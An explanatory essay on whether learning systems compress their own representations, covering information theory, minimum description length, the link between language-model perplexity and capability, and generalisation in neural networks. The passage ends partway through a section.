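# Can a learning system compress its own representations from experience?

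## The question and the ideas it needs

Compression means writing the same information in fewer symbols. Engineers build it into zip files and music formats, but a learning system might also do it without being designed to. A neural network, a program or a brain that repeatedly encounters the same patterns could store the pattern instead of every instance in full.

Human memory provides a simple example. In *Compression in Visual Working Memory* (2009), Brady, Konkle and Alvarez showed people eight colours for one second, arranged as four objects with one colour inside another. One second after the colours disappeared, one position darkened, and people pressed a key to report the colour that had been there. People who saw random arrangements remembered about 2.7 of the eight colours. A second group saw displays in which certain colours were usually paired, such as red inside blue, and by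 the ninth block of sixty trials they remembered 5.4. When the experimenters removed the pairings, the same people remembered 3.0.

Their memory had not grown. When Brady and colleagues estimated its contents in bits instead of colours, both groups held about 10 bits, and the estimate barely changed when the pairings disappeared. The figure of 10 assumes three bits per colour, but the lack of change does not depend on that assumption. The natural reading is that people had learned the pairs, and that a familiar pair took up less memory than two unrelated colours.

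People's errors suggest that they weren't just remembering the blue and guessing the red. If they had been, then when blue appeared with an unusual partner, they would often have mistakenly named its usual one. On such errors, people named the neighbouring colour's usual partner only 9% of the time, against 14% by chance. They also remembered unusual pairs better when familiar pairs were in the same display, as though the familiar pairs had left more room in memory. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* counts this among the first signs of genuine data compression in memory. *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels* suggests that people may instead hold no more in mind than before and retrieve the partner colour from long-term memory when they need it. The difference matters to psychologists, but on either account a shorter record has replaced the literal list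 of eight colours, and only someone who has learned the pairs can use it.

The question is whether a learning system can, in general, find shorter internal codes for the regularities in its experience and reorganise its processing around them. A *regularity* is any pattern in data that allows a shorter description than a literal record. A *representation* is the internal form in which a system holds information about its inputs. A further question is what the system gains. Shorter codes save storage by definition, but it is much less obvious whether they save work.

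### Bits and code length

A bit is one binary digit, enough to settle a choice between two options. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon worked out how many bits a message needs. One of his examples is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Without knowing anything about the source, someone would give every letter two digits (00, 01, 10, 11), so 1,000 letters would take 2,000 bits. Someone who knows the probabilities can write A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. Half the letters then take one bit, a quarter take two and a quarter take three, for an average of 1.75 bits per letter, or about 1,750 bits for the same message. The letters can still be recovered exactly because no codeword is the beginning of another. For example, 0100111 can only mean ABAD.

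A symbol of probability p should get a codeword of about log₂(1/p) bits, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. This is because short codewords are scarce. If A's codeword is 0, every other codeword has to begin with 1, so A uses half the available space. A codeword of n digits uses 1/2ⁿ of the space, which should be divided in proportion to how often each symbol occurs. When the probabilities are not powers of two, Shannon's method rounds the lengths up, which adds less than one bit per codeword.

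A code built this way is only as good as the beliefs behind it. Someone who has the four letters backwards does worse than someone who knows nothing:

| Probabilities given to A, B, C, D | Bits for A, B, C, D | Average bits per letter | Bits for 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 (correct) | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 1.75 | 1,750 |
| 1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 (backwards) | 3, 3, 2, 1 | 2.625 | 2,625 |

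The 1.75 is the source's *entropy*, H = Σ p log₂(1/p), which is the average code length when the code is based on the true probabilities. No lossless code has a shorter average length. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. If the code is based on other probabilities, its average length is the *cross-entropy*, which equals the entropy plus a penalty for the error in those probabilities. In the table, the penalty is 0.25 bits per letter for assuming all letters are equally likely and 0.875 for reversing the probabilities.

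The same arithmetic applies to the colour pairs. Two different colours in a random arrangement can form 56 ordered pairs, so identifying one takes about 5.8 bits. In the patterned displays, Brady and colleagues gave each favoured pair a probability of about 0.215 and every other pair about 0.0027. A favoured pair therefore takes fewer bits than in a random arrangement, about 2.2, and any other pair takes more, about 8.5.

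### From prediction to compression, and back

Good predictors use context. An English reader who sees "q" is nearly certain that "u" comes next. A symbol with probability 0.9 should ideally take only 0.15 bits, but a separate codeword for it takes at least one bit. Arithmetic coding avoids this limit by encoding the whole message at once. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one piece per possible symbol, each as wide as that symbol's probability. The first symbol selects a piece, the coder divides that piece in the same way for the second symbol, and so on. The message ABAD ends in a piece 1/128 wide, which takes about seven bits to identify. The decoder recovers the message by running the same predictor and making the same divisions.

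Any predictor can be used for compression, including a *language model*, a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that the compressed file's size in bits is approximately the sum of −log₂ p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Better predictions therefore make the file smaller.

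Language-model developers track the per-token average of this sum during training and call it *log-perplexity* or cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026) explains it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's loss, and the log-perplexity is the average loss over all tokens. Lower values are better. Developers generally use natural logarithms, which give units called nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits. If "chocolate" had probability 1/4, its loss would be 1.39 nats, or 2 bits. *Perplexity* reverses the logarithm, so an average of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

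The measure is in heavy use. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses log-perplexities that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code, which it had held out of training. Log-perplexity on this sample has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post in which OpenAI released the numbers, describes the core of modern AI as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor on a very large body of data.

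The equivalence between prediction and compression needs a qualification. Arithmetic coding can always turn a predictor into a compressor, but the reverse is less straightforward. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves a two-way equivalence for compressors that preserve order, meaning that the compressed files sort alphabetically in the same order as the originals. An efficient predictor gives such a compressor with an overhead of at most 2 bits per message, regardless of length. An efficient compressor of this kind gives a predictor that is at least as close to the entropy limit.

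The second construction feeds random bits into the decompressor. A message with a codeword n bits long comes out with probability at least 1/2ⁿ, so the decompressor implicitly defines a set of probabilities over messages. Predicting the next token then requires adding up the probabilities of all messages that start with a given prefix. If the code preserves order, those messages are adjacent, and a quick search can find the first and last of them.

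Without that order, the equivalence can fail badly. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Mazor and colleagues show that if they do exist, there are sources that an efficient compressor can compress to exactly their entropy, but on which every efficient predictor has an excess loss that grows in proportion to message length. Language models avoid this problem because arithmetic coding preserves order, but in general a short code doesn't automatically provide a usable prediction.

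### Throwing information away, and the shortest program of all

The compression described so far is *lossless*, meaning that the decoder recovers the input exactly. *Lossy* compression discards information judged irrelevant to some purpose. Bates and Jacobs (2020) give the example of MP3 files, which store sound in roughly a tenth of the bits of an uncompressed file. Rate-distortion theory describes the fewest bits needed for a given amount of error, which depends on which errors matter. Details that matter to the task should get longer codes than the rest.

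Lossy compression is the likelier model for a brain or a network, because neither usually has to reproduce its input perfectly. But claims about lossy compression are easier to get wrong, because a system ends up holding fewer bits whether it forgets irrelevant information or forgets at random. A low bit count therefore proves very little unless someone also checks what the system can still do.

Entropy is also limited because it is defined for a source with probabilities, and much of what looks random statistically isn't. Shannon mentions the digits of π, which have zero entropy as a source because a second machine could compute the same sequence without any transmission. Yet a code based only on how often each digit occurs uses about 3.3 bits per digit, or 3.3 million bits for a million digits, while a program of a few lines can print them all.

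*Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, however long the program runs. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) presents it alongside Shannon's theory as the second great account of information, one that applies to an individual string and needs no probabilities. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator from one language to the other.

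Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, would be the ideal measure for a learner, but no algorithm can compute it. If a program could measure the complexity of any string, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program, with the first included, might take only a few thousand bits to write down. But by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print that string, so the measuring program cannot exist. Trying all the shorter programs does not work either, because some of them run forever and no general method identifies which.

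Any working compressor still gives an upper bound on a string's complexity, and a better one may lower that bound. Researchers can't use the theory to certify that a network has found the shortest description of its data. They can only show that one description is shorter than another. These descriptions are programs, and the definition puts no limit on how slowly the shorter one runs.

### Charging for the model

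A predictor's log-perplexity leaves something out, namely the predictor. The 1,750-bit file is useless to a receiver who lacks the table of codewords, just as a remembered colour pair is useless to someone who never learned the pairs. The principle of *minimum description length*, or MDL, puts the missing cost on the bill. Among competing hypotheses H about data D, it prefers the one that minimises

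L(H) + L(D given H),

the bits needed to write down the model plus the bits needed to write down the data with the model's help. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe MDL as a practical approximation of Kolmogorov complexity. It gives up on finding the best of all programs and chooses within a family someone can actually search.

Suppose that writing down the correct table in the four-letter example takes 20 bits. A message of 1,000 letters then takes 20 + 1,750 = 1,770 bits, compared with 2,000 for the plain two-digit code. A message of 40 letters takes 20 + 70 = 90 bits with the table and only 80 with the plain code. The two totals are equal at 80 letters. Recording a regularity therefore shortens the total only if the regularity comes up often enough to save more bits than it takes to describe, which is a decent explanation of why one shouldn't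 see a pattern in every short run of luck.

The formula also shows why memorisation doesn't compress the data. A "model" that lists all 1,000 letters predicts them perfectly, so L(D given H) falls to zero, but L(H) is now 2,000 bits and the total does not shrink. By the same formula, the colour experiment's estimate of 10 bits is incomplete. It covers only what people held from the current display and omits L(H), their knowledge of the pairs, which was stored elsewhere.

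The formula is awkward to apply to a neural network because someone has to decide how precisely to write down each of the network's numbers, and that choice changes the result. Yang and colleagues describe an alternative, the *prequential code*, which avoids transmitting the model. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on the network and its training procedure. The sender encodes each new batch of data using the network trained on the earlier batches. The receiver decodes the batch and repeats the training so that it can decode the next one. The early batches take many bits to encode, but a learner that picks up the regularities quickly soon needs fewer bits per batch, so its total code is short.

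### What there is to compress

A neural network is a large arithmetic function whose behavior is determined by adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The weights usually stay fixed after training. *Activations* are the internal values the network computes for each input, so they change from one input to the next.

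A toy network from the 1980s was trained to copy eight patterns from its input to its output through a middle layer of only three units. Its designers set the size of that layer, but the compact code came from training, which produced a distinct set of three values for each pattern. Most of the values were near 0 or 1, as in ordinary binary, but a few were halfway between, which a human designer would be unlikely to choose.

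In that network the activations were compressed. "The system compresses" could mean at least four different things, though, and people slide between them:

- The *data*. A language model with an arithmetic coder turns a text file into a smaller text file. This is a fact about the model's predictions and implies nothing about how it is organised inside.
- The *weights*. A network with a billion weights has a billion before and after training. What can shrink is the number of bits someone would need to specify weights that work equally well, for instance because many of them could be rounded off or dropped.
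- The *activations*. The internal signal for an input may keep less about that input than the input contained, as when a network that recognises cats discards the colour of the sofa.
- The *procedures*. A system that has worked out the same sequence of steps fifty times can give the sequence a name and call it, which makes later solutions shorter to write.

A network's activations can appear compressed even when its weights are not. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have studied the two kinds of compression largely separately, and that it was unclear whether they are sides of one property or merely share a name. They point to a known construction in which a network memorises the answers for its training set but still looks well compressed by the classical measure on activations, because the information has moved into the weights, which that measure doesn't cover. They also prove a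 link between the two. Once a network has learned its encoder from the data, a bound on what its activations retain has to include a term for how much the encoder itself depends on the data, and the description length of the weights caps that term.

### What "self-optimising" could mean

The phrase has a weak meaning and some much stronger ones. In the weakest, compression is a *by-product of a fixed training goal*. Ordinary language-model training rewards only the prediction of the next token. If shorter internal codes appear, it is because they help with that prediction or because the training procedure happens to favour them. The people in the colour experiment also fit this meaning, since they were asked only to remember colours.

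Alternatively, compression can be *an explicit part of the goal*. The designer adds a term to the training objective that penalizes the system for the information it keeps, so training balances accuracy against the number of bits kept. Compression is expected in this case, and the interesting question is which information the system discards.

The strongest meaning is *a system that rewrites its own code or library*. Such a system examines procedures it has used, replaces them with shorter or more general ones, and runs the new version from then on. Evidence that compression happens as a by-product of training does not show that a system can do this. In those cases, a training procedure supplied by someone else reorganises the network's weights, and the procedure itself stays the same throughout.

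### The argument

The hopeful view of all this, in which compression is a route to greater ability, runs as follows:

1. Experience is regular.
2. A good predictor holds a short description of that regularity.
3. Learning moves the system's own internal codes towards such a description, without a designer choosing them.
4. A better internal code lets the system do the same task with less computation.
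5. So a system can gain capability by reorganising itself instead of adding hardware.

Hardly anyone disputes that experience is regular. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50% redundant, counting only structure that spans about eight letters. One of his methods was to delete letters and see whether a reader could restore them. The claim about predictors is mostly mathematics, but it has a weakness. Good prediction guarantees a short file, L(D given H), but doesn't guarantee a short description of the predictor, L(H), which could in principle be enormous.

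Whether learning drives a system's internal codes towards short descriptions is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between weights, activations and procedures. Information theory gives the least support to the step from shorter codes to less computation. Code length is measured in bits, while *compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system, and a short program can take a very long time to run.

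The conclusion also depends on whether the system or an engineer does the reorganising. *Algorithmic efficiency* means how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance, and a gain in it can substitute for extra hardware. But such a gain can also come from an engineer designing a better network, in which case the system has not reorganised itself.

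## Whether compressing data well is a measure of intelligence

Arithmetic coding provably turns any predictor into a compressor, and better predictions give smaller files. People often make the stronger claim that a better compressor is a more intelligent system, which has not been proved. Whether it holds depends on which regularities a system has found and what else it can do with them.

The obvious counterexample is a zip program, which shortens a text by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies, though nobody thinks it understands the text. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophical defence of the link between compression and understanding, replies that even a zip program is sensitive to some structure, though that structure may lie in how people record things rather than in the things themselves. On this view, compressors differ in how much predictive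 power they get from their compression, and compression alone doesn't establish what a system has understood.

It seems that a short file can come from a shallow regularity as well as a deep one. If so, file size can't be the definition of intelligence. It could still be a good measure in practice if the systems that compress best can also do the most.

### A text model that compresses pictures

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested how well a model trained on text can compress other kinds of data. They connected an arithmetic coder to Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights trained on internet text and books, and used it to compress a gigabyte of greyscale patches cut from photographs and a gigabyte of recorded speech. They compared it with gzip, a general-purpose compressor, and with PNG and FLAC, which are designed for images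 and audio respectively. They also trained some much smaller networks on Wikipedia alone.

The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size, so lower is better. The last column adds the compressor's size to that of the compressed images.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Images plus compressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 70.7 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 58.5 |
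| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 61.9 |
| Small network, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 216.5 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,048.0 |

Chinchilla beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech, even though it could process only 2,048 bytes at a time, while the other compressors in the table, apart from the small network, could work through the whole file. The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla even lower figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, but the ranking is the same.

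This is surprising because the small network, which had learned Wikipedia well enough to compress it to 17% of its original size, made images and speech more than twice as large. A file grows when a predictor is confidently wrong, as with the reversed code for the four letters. Chinchilla had evidently learned something more general than the small network, which had learned only patterns specific to Wikipedia.

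Delétang and colleagues attribute this to *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its current input while its weights stay fixed. Chinchilla's predictions improved as it moved through each 2,048-byte piece, so training on text had apparently given it some skill at finding regularities in unfamiliar data. That skill is closer to what people mean by intelligence than knowing a lot of English is.

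Because prediction and compression are equivalent, a compressor can also generate data. "Language Modeling Is Compression" tested this by giving gzip and Chinchilla the left half of each row of pixels in a photograph and having each fill in the right half. Neither produced a coherent picture, but gzip's was much noisier.

The last column includes the size of the model itself. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so sending it along with one gigabyte of compressed images makes the total about 140 times larger than the original. Compared with PNG, Chinchilla saves about 105 megabytes per gigabyte of images, so it would have to compress roughly 1.3 terabytes of them before the savings covered its own size. This is the same break-even calculation as for the table of codewords, which made up for its own size after 80 letters, but Chinchilla is far larger than that table.

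Delétang and colleagues found the same trade-off among their small networks. Each amount of data had a best network size, beyond which the extra weights took up more space than they saved by compressing the data further.

Chinchilla predicts well, but its 140 gigabytes of weights are not a short description of anything in the experiment, which is a problem for the claim that a good predictor holds a short description of its data. One defence is that a language model handles far more than a gigabyte of text over its life, so its size becomes negligible when spread over all its uses. Another is that the compressed size should not include every weight. With a prequential code, the sender transmits the training script instead of the weights. Delétang and colleagues note that this gives better compression for oversized networks, but they did not try it with their large models because the sender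 and receiver would both have to train the model, which takes too much computation.

Both defences are reasonable, but they show only that the model's size can be justified, not that its weights contain a compact description.

### Thirty-one models on one line

If compression measures intelligence, models that compress better should also do better on tests. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) checked this with 31 publicly available language models from many organisations. As a stand-in for intelligence, it used average scores on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics.

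For each area, the researchers collected at least about 100 million characters of relevant text: web pages for knowledge, mostly Python code for programming, and research papers for mathematics. They chose recent text to reduce the chance that the models had already seen it. To compare the models fairly, they measured bits per character rather than bits per token, because different models split text into tokens of different lengths. They gave every model the same 1,900 tokens of context, since text is easier to predict when more of the preceding text is available.

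The correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that the models lay exactly on a downward-sloping straight line. On average, a model's score was about 3.1 percentage points away from the line. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95. Individual benchmarks mostly followed the pattern too. Huang and colleagues had not expected this, because rewording a prompt can shift a score by several points.

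This is strong evidence that compression and ability are correlated among models of this kind, partly because the 31 models differed in their training data and tokenizers, and some had quite different architectures. Earlier studies had mostly compared models within one family, or the same model at different stages of training.

A compression score is also harder to inflate than a test score if it is measured on text written after the model's training ended. A developer can raise a benchmark score by training on the questions. Three models in Alibaba's Qwen series did better at mathematics than their compression predicted, and Huang and colleagues found signs that these models had seen benchmark questions during training and left them out of the mathematics fit.

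Huang and colleagues go too far in calling the linear relation a universal principle, partly because it depends on matching the text to the skill. The correlation was much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a model which compresses mathematical writing well tends to be good at mathematics. It gives less support to the idea that compression and intelligence are each a single quantity and that one measures the other.

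The straight line can't continue forever either, because no score can exceed 100%. The models' scores were already close together on HellaSwag, a common-sense test on which they averaged more than 80%. Huang and colleagues warn that the relation may not hold for weak models that have yet to acquire the relevant abilities. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) raises a further doubt about whether the relation is linear for code. Code has strict, unambiguous syntax, and its abstractions are explicit constructs such as functions and classes, but earlier work had treated it as a kind of natural language.

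A correlation doesn't show that compression produces the ability. Training a larger model on more text generally improves both its predictions and its test scores. The 31 models would show much the same correlation if both improvements came from the extra training and neither caused the other.

### OpenAI's scale

Pachocki thinks that most modern AI techniques, though they may seem to each target a particular ability, harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor. He therefore considers progress in compression key to understanding progress in AI. He also wants developers to compare their models' log-perplexity and use it in shared safety standards, which is part of why OpenAI published its own figures.

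overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the levels he reports. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main evaluation data, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

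The table converts these figures from nats to bits per token. The last column shows how much space a million tokens would take up after arithmetic coding.

| Level | Log-perplexity | Bits per token | Million tokens, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 179 kB |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 164 kB |
| Model with new mathematics | 0.76 | 1.10 | 137 kB |
| Expected further capabilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 1.01 to 0.98 | 126 to 123 kB |

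If a token of code averages four characters, the uncompressed file is about 4,000 kB, so even GPT-3.5 compresses it to less than a twentieth of its size. The range where Pachocki expects the next big changes includes one bit per token, where the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as it would be about a coin toss.

The file shrinks by only about a sixth between GPT-4 and the model that produced new mathematics, and the typical probability of the correct next token rises by about 16%. It seems odd that such a small change should separate a chatbot from a model that can do mathematical research.

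A better model can shrink the penalty for wrong probabilities, but not the entropy of the source. Code contains arbitrary choices, such as the name of a variable, that no model could predict, however intelligent. If these account for 0.5 bits per token, the avoidable part of the loss fell from 0.81 bits for GPT-4 to 0.60 for the later model, a drop of about a quarter. If they account for 0.9 bits, the avoidable part fell by half. Nobody knows the true figure, so the same change in log-perplexity could be a modest improvement or a huge one.

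The figures may also not correct for the new tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, a concern mentioned by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces produces fewer tokens, each harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even when the compressed file stays the same size. The file sizes in the table assume that every row uses the same tokenizer.

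### Where loss and ability come apart

The average weights every bit equally, although some matter far more than others. A medical report of 2,000 tokens might end by stating whether a tumour is malignant. At 1.1 bits per token, the report takes up 2,200 bits. A model that assigns both verdicts equal probability needs one bit to encode the verdict, and a model that can work it out from the evidence needs almost none. Learning to make the diagnosis therefore shortens the compressed report by less than 0.05%, and learning the hospital's standard headings might shorten it more.

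A defender can reply that every strong model has already learned the easy regularities, such as the headings, so any further improvement has to come from something harder, such as making the diagnosis. This is plausible, and it would explain why small reductions in loss can accompany large gains in ability. But it isn't guaranteed, because a model can also keep improving by learning more trivia, such as how people name their variables.

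Choosing text that is rich in a skill can help, because it gives that skill more weight in the average. This is consistent with the weaker correlations Huang and colleagues found when the text did not match the test. Recent models also train more heavily on code than older ones did, so OpenAI's figures, which measure loss on code, might exaggerate how much models have improved in general.

Some evidence counters that worry. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of a group of recent models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, using a mix of three datasets for each. The results for the three mixes correlated strongly, and his conclusions barely depended on the choice of mix. Results for individual datasets did not always correlate as well, which suggests that a broad sample of text matters more than the exact subject.

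Even a good average may not show which abilities a model has. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, complaining that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki can link 0.76 to mathematics because he has already seen what that model can do. His forecast for 0.70 to 0.68 is a real prediction, but "further transformative capabilities" is so broad that it would be hard to prove wrong.

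*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic published together with its own loss curve, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss also predicts averages over many tests well, as the results from the 31 models showed. Researchers can therefore use it to rank models and estimate their overall level fairly well. But they can't use it to predict what loss a model needs to prove a particular theorem, which is what people want to know for many purposes.

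The strongest evidence against compression as a measure of intelligence comes from models that compress equally well but differ in ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149, respectively, for capability. Lorica credits much of the difference to *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores.

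OpenAI's own figures show the same pattern over a longer period. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5 being larger, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki himself says that this reasoning does not reduce perplexity. Reasoning can make a model much better at solving problems without making its compressed files any smaller.

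To estimate how much progress of this kind there has been, Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion weights. He measured the log-perplexity of each one's *base model*, meaning the model after pretraining, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a formula that uses a reasoning model's release date and its base model's log-perplexity to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

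At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The first rate is 52% of the second, with an interval of 35% to 75%. So if compression had stopped improving, these models would still have gained ability at about half the speed of the open-weight frontier.

Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to the leading closed models. He thinks the uncertainty is greatest if developers agree to cap perplexity, because they would then put all their effort into other methods. He excluded one large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it did not fit on his machine. Restricting the analysis to a single laboratory could change the estimate more than his simpler checks did, although 52% stayed within the error bars. Release date is also a crude variable that reflects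 anything that improved over those 18 months apart from log-perplexity, so the 52% can't be attributed to reinforcement learning or any other single cause.

Pachocki's account is consistent with these results. If later training only harnesses what pretraining supplies, two models with the same loss can differ in how well their developers have harnessed it. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and later training lets it use that knowledge. On this reading, log-perplexity measures what pretraining supplies.

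That position is sensible, but it is weaker than the claim that compression measures intelligence. A finished system's abilities also depend on what happened after pretraining, which log-perplexity leaves out by design. Similarly, Huang and colleagues studied only base models because later training adapts a model to questions and answers, after which it is no longer a general-purpose compressor of text.

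The measure can also fail in the opposite direction. Ivanov imagines a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing that letter, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test data makes its perplexity infinite. The model would be the worst possible compressor of ordinary text but could still be excellent at nearly everything. High loss therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned little, although low loss is good evidence that it has learned a lot.

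### Solving a puzzle by describing it briefly

All these models had trained on enormous amounts of text before anyone measured their compression, so it is hard to tell what compression contributes by itself. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu used no pretraining in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025).

The CompressARC system works on ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by filling every enclosed area with yellow. The solver must work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid.

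CompressARC starts each puzzle with a fresh network of about 76,000 weights, tiny by modern standards, set to random values. The network's job is to print the entire puzzle, including the missing answer. It works from a set of internal numbers that act as a compressed code for the puzzle. Training adjusts both these numbers and the weights to reduce the sum of two costs:

- the bits needed to specify the internal numbers
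- the bits needed to correct any mistakes in the grids that the puzzle shows

The missing grid adds no bits for corrections, because there is no known answer to correct it against. The network fills it in with whatever its description of the other grids implies. With ten possible colours, a literal record takes about 3.3 bits per cell, or 332 bits for a grid of ten by ten. A network that has captured the yellow-filling rule needs to record only the first grid of each pair, since it can compute the second. The same rule then produces the answer for the new grid without extra bits, while a different answer would need extra bits to describe an exception to the rule.

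CompressARC reduces the total description length by gradient descent, the standard way of training a network through many slight adjustments, rather than by trying candidate programs one by one. A puzzle takes roughly 20 minutes on an RTX 4070, a graphics card made for home computers. CompressARC solved 34.75% of the puzzles in the public training set and 20% of those in the harder evaluation set. Despite the name "training set", it carried nothing over from one puzzle to another in either set.

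Large pretrained models have scored far higher on ARC-AGI than CompressARC, but CompressARC is the cleanest evidence for the link between compression and intelligence. It was trained only on the puzzle it was solving, and searching for a short description was enough to find the right answer in a fifth of the harder cases. A system that merely stored the example grids would have no basis for filling in a new one.

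Liao and Gu built some knowledge of how ARC-AGI puzzles tend to work into the network. It treats all colours alike, as well as all rotations, reflections and orderings of the examples. It also has operations for passing information along rows, columns and diagonals. A person would have learned most of this knowledge from experience.

The built-in symmetries also make it difficult for the network's weights to store the puzzle, which matters because CompressARC leaves the weights out of the bit count it minimises. At two bytes each, the weights would take up about 150 kB, far more than the puzzle. Without some other restraint, they could contain a copy of the grids, which would then appear to have been compressed to nothing. But a network that treats all colours alike can't output red rather than blue unless its internal numbers distinguish the two, and the bit count includes those numbers.

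CompressARC shows that searching for a short description can replace much experience, if someone has chosen a suitable language for the descriptions. It doesn't show that a system can improve with practice, because CompressARC discards its network after twenty minutes on one puzzle and starts the next from random weights.

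## Whether training finds short descriptions in a network's weights

CompressARC found short descriptions because it was trained to minimize their length in bits. Ordinary training has no such goal, and most networks have more than enough weights to store every answer in their training data. They often do well on new examples anyway, and for years nobody could explain why.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that a network can classify new photographs well even when it is able to memorize random labels. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. One network had about 1.65 million weights, or 33 per training photograph. It learned every training label and classified 86% to 89% of new photographs correctly, depending on the settings. When the researchers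 replaced all the labels with random ones and trained the same network again, it also learned every label, but it did no better than guessing on new photographs.

The number of weights can't explain why the network generalised when the labels were true, because it had just as many when they were random. Standard techniques for discouraging memorisation don't explain it either, since the network still reached 86% without two of them. Six years later, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) reported that there was still no satisfactory explanation.

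Compression may explain why a network trained on correctly labeled photographs can also label new ones. True labels depend on what is in the photographs, so a short rule can predict most of them, while random labels have no description shorter than a list of every label. A network that had found the short rule would also get new photographs right.

The behaviour of memorising networks fits this idea. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same random labels, each from different starting weights. The networks agreed on the training photographs but gave confident, conflicting answers on new ones. Networks trained on true labels mostly agreed on both. The more random labels the networks had to learn, the fewer times they needed to see each one. Nobody knows why, but it means memorisation wasn't quite like filling in a lookup table.

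### Why counting weights overstates what they hold

At 32 bits each, the network's 1.65 million weights take up 53 million bits. A plain list of the 50,000 labels takes only 166,000 bits. By the minimum description length (MDL) formula, L(H) + L(D given H), the network looks like a poor description of the labels, over 300 times longer than the list.

But many of those 53 million bits make no difference to what the network does. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, treat every possible setting of the weights as a point in a space. If a network works equally well throughout a large region of that space, a sender only has to identify the region. A region that fills a thousandth of the space takes about 10 bits to identify, and one that fills a millionth takes about 20.

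Classical MDL theory assumes that any change to the weights changes the network's predictions. Encoding the weights then takes about ½ log₂ n bits each for n training examples, or nearly 13 million bits in total for the CIFAR-10 network. Urdshals and colleagues prove a version without that assumption, in which the *learning coefficient* replaces half the number of weights. This coefficient measures how quickly the region of good weight settings shrinks as the permitted error decreases, and redundant weights lower it.

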